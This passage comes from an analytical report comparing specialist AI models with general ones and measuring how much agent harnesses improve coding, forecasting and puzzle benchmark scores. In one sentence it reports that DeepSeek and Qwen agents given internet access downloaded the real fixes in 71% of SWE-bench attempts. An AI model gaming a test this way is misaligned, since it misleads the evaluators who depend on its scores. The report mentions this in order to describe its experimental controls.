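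Developers of general models can also buy access to private data, so such data protects a specialist only while its owner keeps it private. Cursor's *Grok 4.5* describes a model that the company trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real sessions between developers and agents. It was Cursor's first model intended for work beyond software engineering. SpaceX has since bought Cursor.

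### Two specialists that general models overtook

In 2023, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, from scratch on text that was about half financial. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did better on most of the financial tasks. This illustrates the risk of specialising too early with too small a model. It is weaker evidence about today's specialist models, which start from strong general models and rely much more on RL.

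A better documented case comes from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), in which OpenAI compares two of its own systems. The first, o1-ioi, was specialized for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI continued o1's RL with an emphasis on hard programming problems, then added hand-built rules for choosing among the model's answers.

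Each contest problem has several subtasks. For each subtask, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs and 256 test inputs. The system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all 256 inputs, ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups. Like the human contestants, it could submit up to 50 programs per problem.

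OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, which was trained with much more RL but had no rules designed for the contest. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,024 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce. A gold medal required about 360 of 600 points.

| System | How programs were chosen | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
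| o1-ioi | Hand-built rules | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computation used | 50 | 395.64 |

With the same limit of 50 submissions, the more general model, o3, won by more than 180 points. The specialist's score rose by about 150 points when it no longer had to choose which programs to submit, so it could often write a better program than the ones it had submitted. o3 did some checking in its own reasoning, often by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of the faster one it meant to submit.

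On the contest site Codeforces, extra RL on coding accounted for only about a quarter of the specialist's gain over the original o1, and its selection rules accounted for the rest. The original o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra RL raised it to 1807, rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full set of rules raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without the rules.

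If SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* is right that o1 and o3 share the same base model, GPT-4o, then o3 outperformed the combination of o1 and hand-built rules because of more RL, not better pretraining. OpenAI didn't report how o3 would have done with those rules, so the results don't show whether the rules had stopped being useful.

### Composer and the price of a coding task

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. It scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for its base model, Kimi K2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%.

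Composer 2 beat its base model, Kimi K2.5, by 25 points on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, but by only 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual when both models ran in Cursor's harness. Moonshot AI reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own setup, just 0.7 points below Composer 2's 73.7%. Some of the difference between benchmarks is probably real specialisation in what Cursor's users ask for, and some may be familiarity with the harness.

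Composer 2.5 followed in May, with more training on the same base model. In an outside test, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 62 on an index of coding agents, up from 48 for Composer 2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66 and GPT-5.5 65, each in its maker's own harness. Composer 2.5 cost $0.07 per task in its standard version and $0.44 in a faster version, compared with $4.10 for Opus and $4.82 for GPT-5.5.

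The roughly sixtyfold difference in price compares Composer with its rivals at their most expensive settings. At medium effort, comparable agents cost $1.24 to $2.21, still at least 17 times as much as the standard version of Composer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer also ranked second on time per task in the same tests. So by May 2026, Composer was much cheaper than its rivals and relatively fast, but slightly less capable than the best general models.

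This table shows scores on later editions of CursorBench. Each edition has harder tasks, so a drop in Composer 2.5's score from one edition to the next doesn't mean that the model got worse. Scores can only be compared within a row.

| CursorBench edition | Composer 2.5 | Best general model | Cheapest general model that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 63.2% | Opus 4.7, 64.8% | Not reported |
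| 3.2 | 56.1% at $0.44 | Fable 5, 70.5% at $17.32 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 56.8% at $0.82 |
| 4.0 | 27.7% at $0.68 | Opus 5.5, 57.8% at $13.43 | Haiku 5.5, 30.9% at $0.08 |

In edition 3.2, Cursor lists general models that score up to 14 points higher than Composer 2.5, but none that matches its score for less money. By edition 4.0, Cursor's own results showed that Composer had lost this cost advantage, which had lasted roughly half a year. At its lowest effort setting, Haiku 5.5, a small general model from Anthropic, scored slightly higher than Composer for about an eighth of the price. At high effort, it scored 42.3% for less than half of Composer's price.

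Pricing contributed as well as new models. Between the two editions, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, and its cost per task at high effort fell from $0.82 to $0.25 even though it used more tokens. A specialist model can therefore lose its cost advantage without any general model improving.

The newer tasks also suited Composer less. GPT-5.6 Terra at medium effort was 6 points behind Composer 2.5 in edition 3.2 of CursorBench and level with it in edition 4.0, which concentrates on longer tasks. Composer 2.5 had not changed, so part of its earlier advantage probably depended on the kind of work in the test. However, small differences on CursorBench may be noise, and the gap between two models can narrow because both score lower on a harder test.

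### Apex and the value of customer outcomes

Intercom's Apex 1.0, also released in March 2026, is more likely to have a lead in ability. It writes the answers for Fin, which previously used general models. The base is an open model with hundreds of billions of weights. Intercom would not tell VentureBeat which one, citing competition and a plan to change bases over time.

VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives Intercom's figures for the share of customer problems each model resolved without a human.

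| Model | Problems resolved |
|---|---|
| Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |

Intercom also says that Apex costs about a fifth as much to run as a leading general model, responds 0.6 seconds faster than the next fastest model and makes up facts 65% less often than Sonnet 4.6. The price to customers stayed at $0.99 per resolved problem, so Intercom kept the saving.

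Intercom's developer page gives the 2-point lead as 2.8%, which is the same result expressed as a relative gain. *Announcing Fin Apex* reports a larger gain at a games company, whose resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. But Apex had replaced Sonnet 4.0 in Fin, so the 7 points include whatever a newer general model would have added.

A gain of two percentage points still matters to a company with millions of customers, but it is a small part of Fin's total progress. Fin resolved 23% of problems when it launched and averaged 67% by the time of the Apex announcement. For almost all of that period, a general model wrote the answers, although Intercom had begun replacing other parts of the system with its own models.

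A small lead could last unusually long in customer service. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, from different companies, scored the same, and VentureBeat reports that 2 points is more than a new generation of general models typically adds. Many of the remaining problems may need a refund decision or a missing document rather than a cleverer answer. If so, general progress would close the gap slowly, but widening it would also be hard for Apex.

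All these figures come from Intercom, which sells the product, and nobody outside the company seems to have published a test. Testing became easier about a week after the launch, when Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* announced that other developers could use its models. Intercom also trains on resolutions, charges for them and reports them, so if its definition counts some customers who gave up, the training, the billing and the reported figures will all share the error. Hale's (2026) *Salesforce snaps up customer service software giant Fin for $3.6bn* reports that Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy the company for $3.6 billion.

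Some of Intercom's specialist models only need to match a general model at a lower cost. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that the company was spending $250,000 a month on GPT to summarise customers' problems, and replaced it with a fine-tuned 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The $250,000 was the original spending, although the title presents it as the saving. Fin's own page lists a 12.5% cost reduction for its summariser.

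### A forecasting bot on a small budget

*Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a much smaller experiment to examine whether an individual developer should spend money on RL or on a better harness. The developer built a bot for a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train o4-mini on 979 samples from 344 questions. Accuracy made up 60% of the reward and the quality of the reasoning 40%. Training cost $1,670 and took nearly 13 hours, on top of about 35 hours of the developer's own work.

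The tuned model ran in an elaborate harness, in which three teams researched and forecast each question until their predictions nearly agreed. The comparison models were untuned versions of o4-mini, which did some research, made five forecasts and took the median. A score of zero on this scale is no better than random guessing.

| Questions | Tuned model, elaborate harness | o4-mini, simple harness |
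|---|---|---|
| Numeric (9) | 14.59 | 9.25 |
| Yes or no (26) | −0.70 | 2.40 |
| All (35) | 3.23 | 4.16 |

The developer concluded that time spent improving the harness would have helped more than fine-tuning, but the data can't establish that. The tuned bot differed from the baseline in both its training and its harness, so either could have caused the difference in their scores. The sample was also only 35 questions, and one different outcome could have reversed the ranking. The baseline led by about 33 points in total, while the post lists a 77-point win and a 62-point loss for the tuned bot on single questions.

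Those two questions do illustrate how a narrow reward can teach a habit that is only sometimes right. Both were about whether the forecasts of other Metaculus users would stay or move above a certain level. On the first, the tuned model found a reliable source on company values, relied on it and was right. On the second, it found sound legal analysis and confidently predicted that forecasters would soon react to it, but they didn't. The reward had not covered the choice of sources, and OpenAI's data rules had required the developer to compress the web research in the training samples, so the model had practised using research but not finding it.

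Larger efforts have had more success. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on questions from a prediction market, and it matched or beat leading general models on accuracy. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports a significant improvement in the open model gpt-oss-120b. These results show that RL can improve forecasting, so the LessWrong result is better read as evidence that a small budget may not be enough.

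Even so, models trained to forecast have not replaced harnesses. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* reports that a DeepSeek model trained with RL was entered in Metaculus competitions in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars. The best systems still seemed to combine extensive research software with forecasts from several models. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, estimates that a good harness improves forecasting about as much as nine months of progress in general models.

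### Retraining on a new base

A specialist's developer can respond to a better general model by repeating the training on a better base. Whether this restores the lead depends on two differences. Write b for the base's score, s for the specialist's and g for the best general model's. The specialist's lead is

s − g = (s − b) − (g − b),

or the uplift from domain training minus the base's original gap to the best general model. For Composer 2 on CursorBench, the uplift was 25.3 points and the gap to GPT-5.4 was 27.9, so the specialist ended up 2.6 points behind. Mercor's large Qwen model gained 11 points on APEX-Agents, but Mercor also reports a score of 49.6% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is 33 points above where the Qwen model started.

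Domain training can therefore help each new base model as much as it helped the last, even if the resulting specialist never outperforms the best general models. If open models fall further behind those models, the same gain no longer closes the gap.

Further domain training can keep improving a model on an old base for a while. Composer 2.5 scored 11 points higher than Composer 2 on CursorBench 3.1 without a new base, so domain training had not run into severely diminishing returns. Cursor's additional training made up about 85% of the compute that went into Composer 2.5. But Kimi K3, a later general model from the developer of Composer's base, scored higher without any of Cursor's training. At its highest effort, it reached 60.8% on CursorBench 3.2, compared with 56.1% for Composer 2.5, though it cost six times as much per task.

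Fin has published the closest thing to a test of retraining. Apex 2.0 combines a stronger base model with new training data, and the company reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than with Apex 1.0. It has not published how much of the gain came from the base model, or how Apex 2.0 compares with current general models on the same work. A separate model for multi-step requests resolved 15% more than Claude Sonnet 5, the best general model Fin tested on them. This suggests that a specialist with good outcome data can still outperform a newer generation of general models, but Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5.

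Cursor instead helped to train larger, broader models. Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% on CursorBench 3.2, but that score is hard to interpret because the model's training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. Its successor, Grok 4.6, which Cursor presents as an early result of joining SpaceX, scored 41.4% on CursorBench 4.0 at $6.10 per task, while Haiku 5.5 scored 42.3% at $0.32. Cursor did not take the lead on a benchmark drawn from its own engineers' sessions, despite having an enormous record of how developers work and far more computing power than before.

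## Harnesses around a single model

Developers of specialist models have to repeat the training for every new base model. A harness is easier to reuse, since developers can often put a new model into it on the day of release, but they then need to know whether the harness still helps. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, and some of the gains researchers and vendors report are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same agent.

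### From one command-line tool to a full product

All harnesses run the same basic loop, but some do much more for the model at each step. The open-source mini-SWE-agent, a common research baseline, gives the model one tool, a command line, and the model uses shell commands to read, search and edit files. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products that do more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares all three, and *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the commercial designs into components.

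| Job | mini-SWE-agent | Full product |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One command line | A command line and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files |
| Instructions and tool descriptions sent at every step | About 800 tokens | About 7,000 tokens in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code |
| Long histories | Keeps everything, and the run ends if the context window overflows | Shortens the history automatically |
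| Planning | Left to the model | A task list that the model updates and the harness keeps in view |
| Recovery | Left to the model, which sees the output of each command | Varies: if a response hits the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not |

Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. They tested each on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. Separate file tools raised the score by 4.6 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A task list brought small gains. Shortening the history cut the tokens sent to the models by 54% and 77% respectively, but it also lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Hu and colleagues think it removed details the models needed later. The agents also took 41% and 62% fewer steps, so some may have stopped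 too early.

All the components together, including subagents, added 7.4 points with Qwen and 6.2 with DeepSeek. They seem to have helped partly by changing how much the agent explored. On one task, the Qwen agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On another task, it ran the original only 3 times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 62%, but with all the components it ran the original 45 times and passed 75%.

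The value of recovery is clearest with very small models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a model with 0.75 billion weights that tried to list a folder from the command line and got the path wrong. It issued the listing command 274 times, almost always in identical form, until the error messages filled its context window. The harness, a minimal one called pi, did not stop it. Wang and Huang's own harness, Mingbird, has a separate tool for listing folders, blocks repeated calls and clears the context when it fills up. With Mingbird, the same model scored 0.79 out of 1 on that task. Removing a single rule against repetition lowered Mingbird's average score by 0.41 across 18 tasks. That estimate is noisy because it rests on one run per task, but on eight tasks only the version with the rule produced any of the required files.

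### Comparing a new harness with a second run of the old one

If a score rises from 50% to 54% with a new harness, the gain could be chance, because rerunning the old harness might have produced the same rise. Liu and Han cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports, in which ten runs of the same setup produced scores that differed by up to 6 points. Most published comparisons run each model only once in each harness.

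Liu and Han therefore used reruns as their baseline. They ran seven models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix in 71% of their attempts.

On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome between pass and fail on 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching model changed 26%. The agents' behaviour followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means that two attempts edited exactly the same files, reruns scored 0.80, harness switches 0.79 and model switches 0.74.

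Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, where they could measure small differences more precisely. Averaged over those models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. So on these bug reports, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool, did about as well as Claude Code, which sends twenty times as much introductory text.

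Results for single models are less certain. With 445 tasks, the experiment would detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time, but with 45 tasks it would miss a 13-point difference half the time. A gain of 2 or 3 points for a particular model could therefore be real but go undetected. It could also appear by chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference for that run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

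Some pairings of model and harness showed larger effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the 445 tasks. In 34 attempts, the model's response hit the length limit and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue; 33 of those attempts failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement was just short of statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but by less than 2 on the larger set. A harness's gain with one model is therefore poor evidence of its gain with another.

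Costs differed more than scores. With Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference within the noise. A light harness can also be expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because it averaged 141 steps, against Claude Code's 104, and each step sends the history again.

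Two other studies also found that harnesses often change scores little. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Scores for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the software that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own models with a neutral harness. The tasks came from private code projects and from contest problems published after the models' documented training cutoffs, so leaks into the training data are unlikely but possible. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.3 points lower in Anthropic's software than in the neutral harness, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.3 points higher in OpenAI's. Both uncertainty intervals easily included zero.

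Arjmandi's average for Opus may combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's software trailed by 9 points on tasks from real code projects and led by 24 points on programming-contest problems. But there were only 19 contest problems, and Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the data.

Work on a mature harness also shows signs of diminishing returns. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought a fixed model no significant gain while nearly doubling its token use. In their own tests with Claude Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code scored within one task of the current release on the 45 hardest tasks, as did versions without the file-editing tools or without the command line.

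### Where gaps of 30 points or more come from

Some reported gaps are far too large to be noise. In one comparison that Liu and Han cite, a harness scored 19.1% on a coding benchmark with a minimal adapter (the software that connects a harness to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one. The 54-point difference reflects how well the harness was connected to the benchmark, so a developer who already has a working connection can't expect to gain it.

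The best-known gap between harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 in the benchmark's Standard harness and 99.9% for $19,000 in another harness, the Provider Adapter. The two runs used different amounts of reasoning, but Huxiu's *YC最新判断：Harness比模型更重要* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, gives a Provider Adapter score of 98.6% at the same reasoning effort as the 62.7% run, so switching harness alone raised the score by 35.9 points.

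The two harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and shortens the history when it gets long. Without that reasoning, the model probably has to work out much of a game again. Two figures in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* fit this explanation. The adapter used 49% fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved at the same reasoning setting, and Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none.

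The gain is real, but much of it comes from restoring the model's reasoning, which the Standard harness had discarded. Someone whose harness already keeps that reasoning would not see a similar gain. The example still shows how badly a test in one harness can understate what a model can do.

These results give no sign that the uplift from a better harness shrinks as models improve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and shortening the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol gained 25 points and closed 29% of its gap to 100%, while Astra gained 36 points and closed 96% of its gap. The change in log-odds was also larger for Astra, at 3.7 against 1.4. Astra scored higher in the poorer harness than Sol did in the better one. These comparisons are loose because OpenAI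 tested Sol on the public games, while ARC Prize tested Astra on games it mostly keeps private.

By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores between 97% and 100% for the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which leaves almost no room on the benchmark to measure further gains.

### Why studies disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more

Several researchers have tried to measure how much of the difference in agents' scores comes from the model and how much from the harness, and their answers differ widely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model when models of similar ability work on long tasks. They tested three models in three versions of a harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice.

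| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between harnesses averaged 18.5 squared points and the variance between models 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. But Zhang and colleagues chose the models because they had similar scores on a coding leaderboard, so the variance between them was almost certain to be small. Noise could account for most of that variance. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, three identical models would show a variance of about 2.2. The ratio is therefore very weak evidence of how much models matter.

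The full version scored 8.5 to 13 points higher than the minimal one on every model, and this improvement is harder to dismiss. It seems to conflict with Liu and Han's finding that a minimal harness does as well as a full product on bug reports from the same benchmark. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues' minimal version lacked features such as retries after failed tool calls, so it was a weaker baseline than mini-SWE-agent. They also stopped every run after 50 steps, which would lower the score of a harness that wastes steps.

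In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for 1.5%. Their models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while their two harnesses were both simple loops that differed mainly in how the model called its tools. Because the models differed much more than the harnesses, the model was bound to explain more of the variance.

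In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a broader sample of 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which usually tests each model both in a general harness and in one built for the benchmark. After they adjusted for the benchmark and the cost of each run, harnesses explained more of the remaining differences than models did. But better models tend to cost more, so adjusting for cost removes some of the models' contribution. The results also depend heavily on the general harness, in which a model has to write Python code for every action. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

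These percentages describe only the models and harnesses each study included. They don't show whether uplift shrinks as models improve, because a harness could explain much of the variance while helping every model equally. Gundlach and colleagues found that harnesses often don't help every model equally, which is more relevant to that question. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, a specialised harness made the models both cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, another specialised harness helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the harness changed. The leaderboard covers too little time to show how these effects change between model generations.

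### Smaller gains on bug fixing

The most direct evidence that harnesses add less as models improve comes from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Hu and colleagues looked up how much three more elaborate harnesses improved on the same model's score in mini-SWE-agent, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.80% and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.93%.

| Harness | Gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gain with Claude 4 Sonnet | Failures removed with 3.7 | Failures removed with 4 |
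|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13.60 points | 5.47 points | 29% | 16% |
| SWE-agent | 9.60 points | 4.07 points | 20% | 12% |
| "Tools" (as listed) | 10.40 points | 7.47 points | 22% | 21% |

OpenHands and SWE-agent also removed a smaller share of the remaining failures, so a ceiling effect does not explain the decline in their gains. The gain from OpenHands fell from 0.57 to 0.25 in log-odds. The third harness removed almost the same share of failures with both models.

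The scores come from separate leaderboard entries, so variation between reruns matters here too. Each change in uplift depends on four scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, at the low end of the figures Liu and Han cite, the change has a standard deviation of about 3. OpenHands' drop of 8.1 points is probably more than noise, but the third harness's drop of 2.9 may not be. The three drops are also not independent, because they all use the same two mini-SWE-agent scores. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mini-SWE-agent score was low by chance, all three of its gains look too large.

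In the same results, models one generation newer scored about as much in a simple harness as the older model did in an elaborate one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.40% in OpenHands, while in mini-SWE-agent Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.93% and Claude 4 Opus scored 67.60%.

Hu and colleagues then ran their own comparison of OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Among five Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage narrowed from about 6 percentage points for the weakest to 2.7 for the strongest. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the drop is about 10 tasks out of 300, roughly as much as results could vary between reruns, and Hu and colleagues report no reruns. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest and helped those in the middle more. With the strongest, OpenCode scored 34.3% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%.

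A more recent data set shows the same pattern. The financial software company Ramp tested models both in their makers' own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) compared the difference between each model's two scores with its score on a general index of intelligence. Across 13 models, the stronger ones tended to lose less in the generic harness. GPT-6 Luna fell from 52.4% to 42.6%, while Claude Fable 5.2 fell only from 73.4% to 73.0%. The makers' own harnesses removed 17% of Luna's failures but only 1% of Fable's, so Fable's smaller gain is not due to its having less room to improve.

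The trend explains only 30% of the variation (p = 0.051), and it has clear exceptions. For example, Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have nearly the same index score, but one lost 0.8 points and the other 9.8. Each company has its own harness, so a small loss can also mean that the company's harness is not very good.

The strongest case for shrinkage comes from comparing the leaderboard with Liu and Han's experiment. Elaborate harnesses added 10 to 14 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code added an average of 0.2 points with the four more recent models that Liu and Han tested on 445 tasks. Even the weakest of the four scored about 70% in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 53% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The drop in harness gains is too large to be noise, though part of it may come from mini-SWE-agent, which has also had new releases since the older entries.

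However, the four recent models show no sign of further shrinkage. Claude Code scored slightly lower than mini-SWE-agent with the two Qwen models and slightly higher with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Opus 5.5. With Opus 5.5, it raised the score from 93.1% to 95.1%, which removed 29% of the failures, the same share that OpenHands removed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 90% interval for this gain runs from 0.4 to 3.9 points, so the true gain may be much smaller.

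### Larger gains on longer tasks

Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on longer, more open tasks. They compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent on 70 ProgramBench tasks and on the 54 tasks in GitTaskBench, where an agent must work out for itself how to reach a goal using an existing code project. Only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode on ProgramBench. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max in one family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other.

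The contrast is clearest when the same models run in the same two harnesses on different benchmarks. The ProgramBench figures here cover all 200 tasks.

| Model | OpenCode's gain on SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode's gain on ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 points | 8.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 points | 7.3 points |

Although the harness had almost stopped helping these models fix bugs, it still helped them rebuild whole programs. Claude Code gave slightly larger gains on ProgramBench, of 9.5 and 7.6 points.

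*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most direct test of whether harnesses add less as models improve. It tested five models with three harnesses on GAIA, with three attempts at each question. The first harness was a plain loop, the second added a planner and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. Before collecting any data, Starace registered the prediction that the gap between the best and worst harness would be smaller for more capable models.

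The prediction failed on the harder questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, scoring 56% in the plain loop and 84% with a planner and rater. The smaller Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, had gaps of 22 and 26 points. On the easier questions, the gap fell with capability, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

The gap between a model's best and worst harness includes harm from bad harnesses as well as uplift from good ones. On the easier questions, Haiku did worst in the harness that planned first, scoring about 23%. Its large gap mostly reflects harm from a complicated harness, so the gap shrinks from Haiku to Opus because the harm shrinks. A better measure of uplift is the gain from the plain loop to the harness with a planner and rater. On the harder questions, this gain was 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, so it grew with capability. For Gemini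 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, it was 6 and 2 points, neither clearly different from zero.

Three features of the study weaken the result. The harnesses had different tools. The plain loop had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained about equally from both structured harnesses, as one would expect if the tools made most of the difference. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money, and a model that can plan in its own reasoning may have less need for a separate planner. Finally, the Claude figures above exclude runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gain to 14 points for Opus and 11 for Haiku.

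The study is therefore good evidence against a general rule that stronger models gain less from a harness, but only weak evidence that they gain more. Gains increased with capability only among one company's models, and the tools may have caused that pattern.

### Too weak to use a harness, or too strong to need it

Hu and colleagues propose a pattern that could reconcile these results. A weak model can't use a complex harness, a somewhat better one gains a lot from it, and a very strong one gains little on familiar tasks because it can solve them with a simple harness. On harder and less familiar tasks, even the best models are still in the middle of this range, so a complex harness helps them most there. The gain would then rise and then fall as models improve, much like the gain from repeated attempts.

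The DeepSeek results on SWE-bench Pro show this rise and fall, and DeepSeek-R1, the weakest of those models, fits the explanation. It averaged only 8 tool calls per task in OpenCode, against 16 in mini-SWE-agent, so it was hardly using the extra tools. Haiku's poor results in the harness that planned first also fit. But the Qwen models show only the decline, and no family shows the full rise and fall on ProgramBench or GitTaskBench. Each model was run only once in each harness, so some of the ups and downs are bound to be noise.

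Even a very weak model can benefit from a suitable harness. Wang and Huang's smallest model is far weaker than any in Hu and colleagues' study, yet it averaged 0.66 in Mingbird, compared with 0.17 in pi. In mini-SWE-agent it scored 0.01, mostly because it could not keep to the required reply format. A harness that doesn't hinder a strong model can therefore be almost unusable for a very weak one. The harnesses that weak models fail to exploit were mostly built for strong models, so the fit between model and harness may matter more than complexity.

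Wang and Huang's results also show how much the trend with model size depends on the baseline harness. As model size grew from 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights, Mingbird's lead over pi shrank from 0.48 to 0.08 points on a scale of 0 to 1, while its lead over mini-SWE-agent grew from 0.65 to 0.82. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't tell from four model sizes whether the effect of a harness grows or shrinks.

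The role of familiarity is the least certain part of the explanation. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models heavily on tasks like those in SWE-bench, which would make a harness less necessary on those tasks. They did not test this, and the tasks in their benchmarks differ in length as well as familiarity. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max processed about 0.8 million prompt tokens per task on SWE-bench Pro and 4 million on ProgramBench.

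Other evidence suggests length may matter more. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet editing and data analysis, which look different from bug reports, and found no consistent difference between harnesses there either. Arjmandi's tasks were probably new to the models, and the companies' own software still gave no clear advantage on average. If length is the main factor, a harness should lose its value on each kind of task as models learn to finish it reliably, but keep its value on tasks too long for current models to manage alone. A direct test would vary task length within one type of task and run several generations of models in both a simple and a complex harness, repeating each run.

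## Several agents working together

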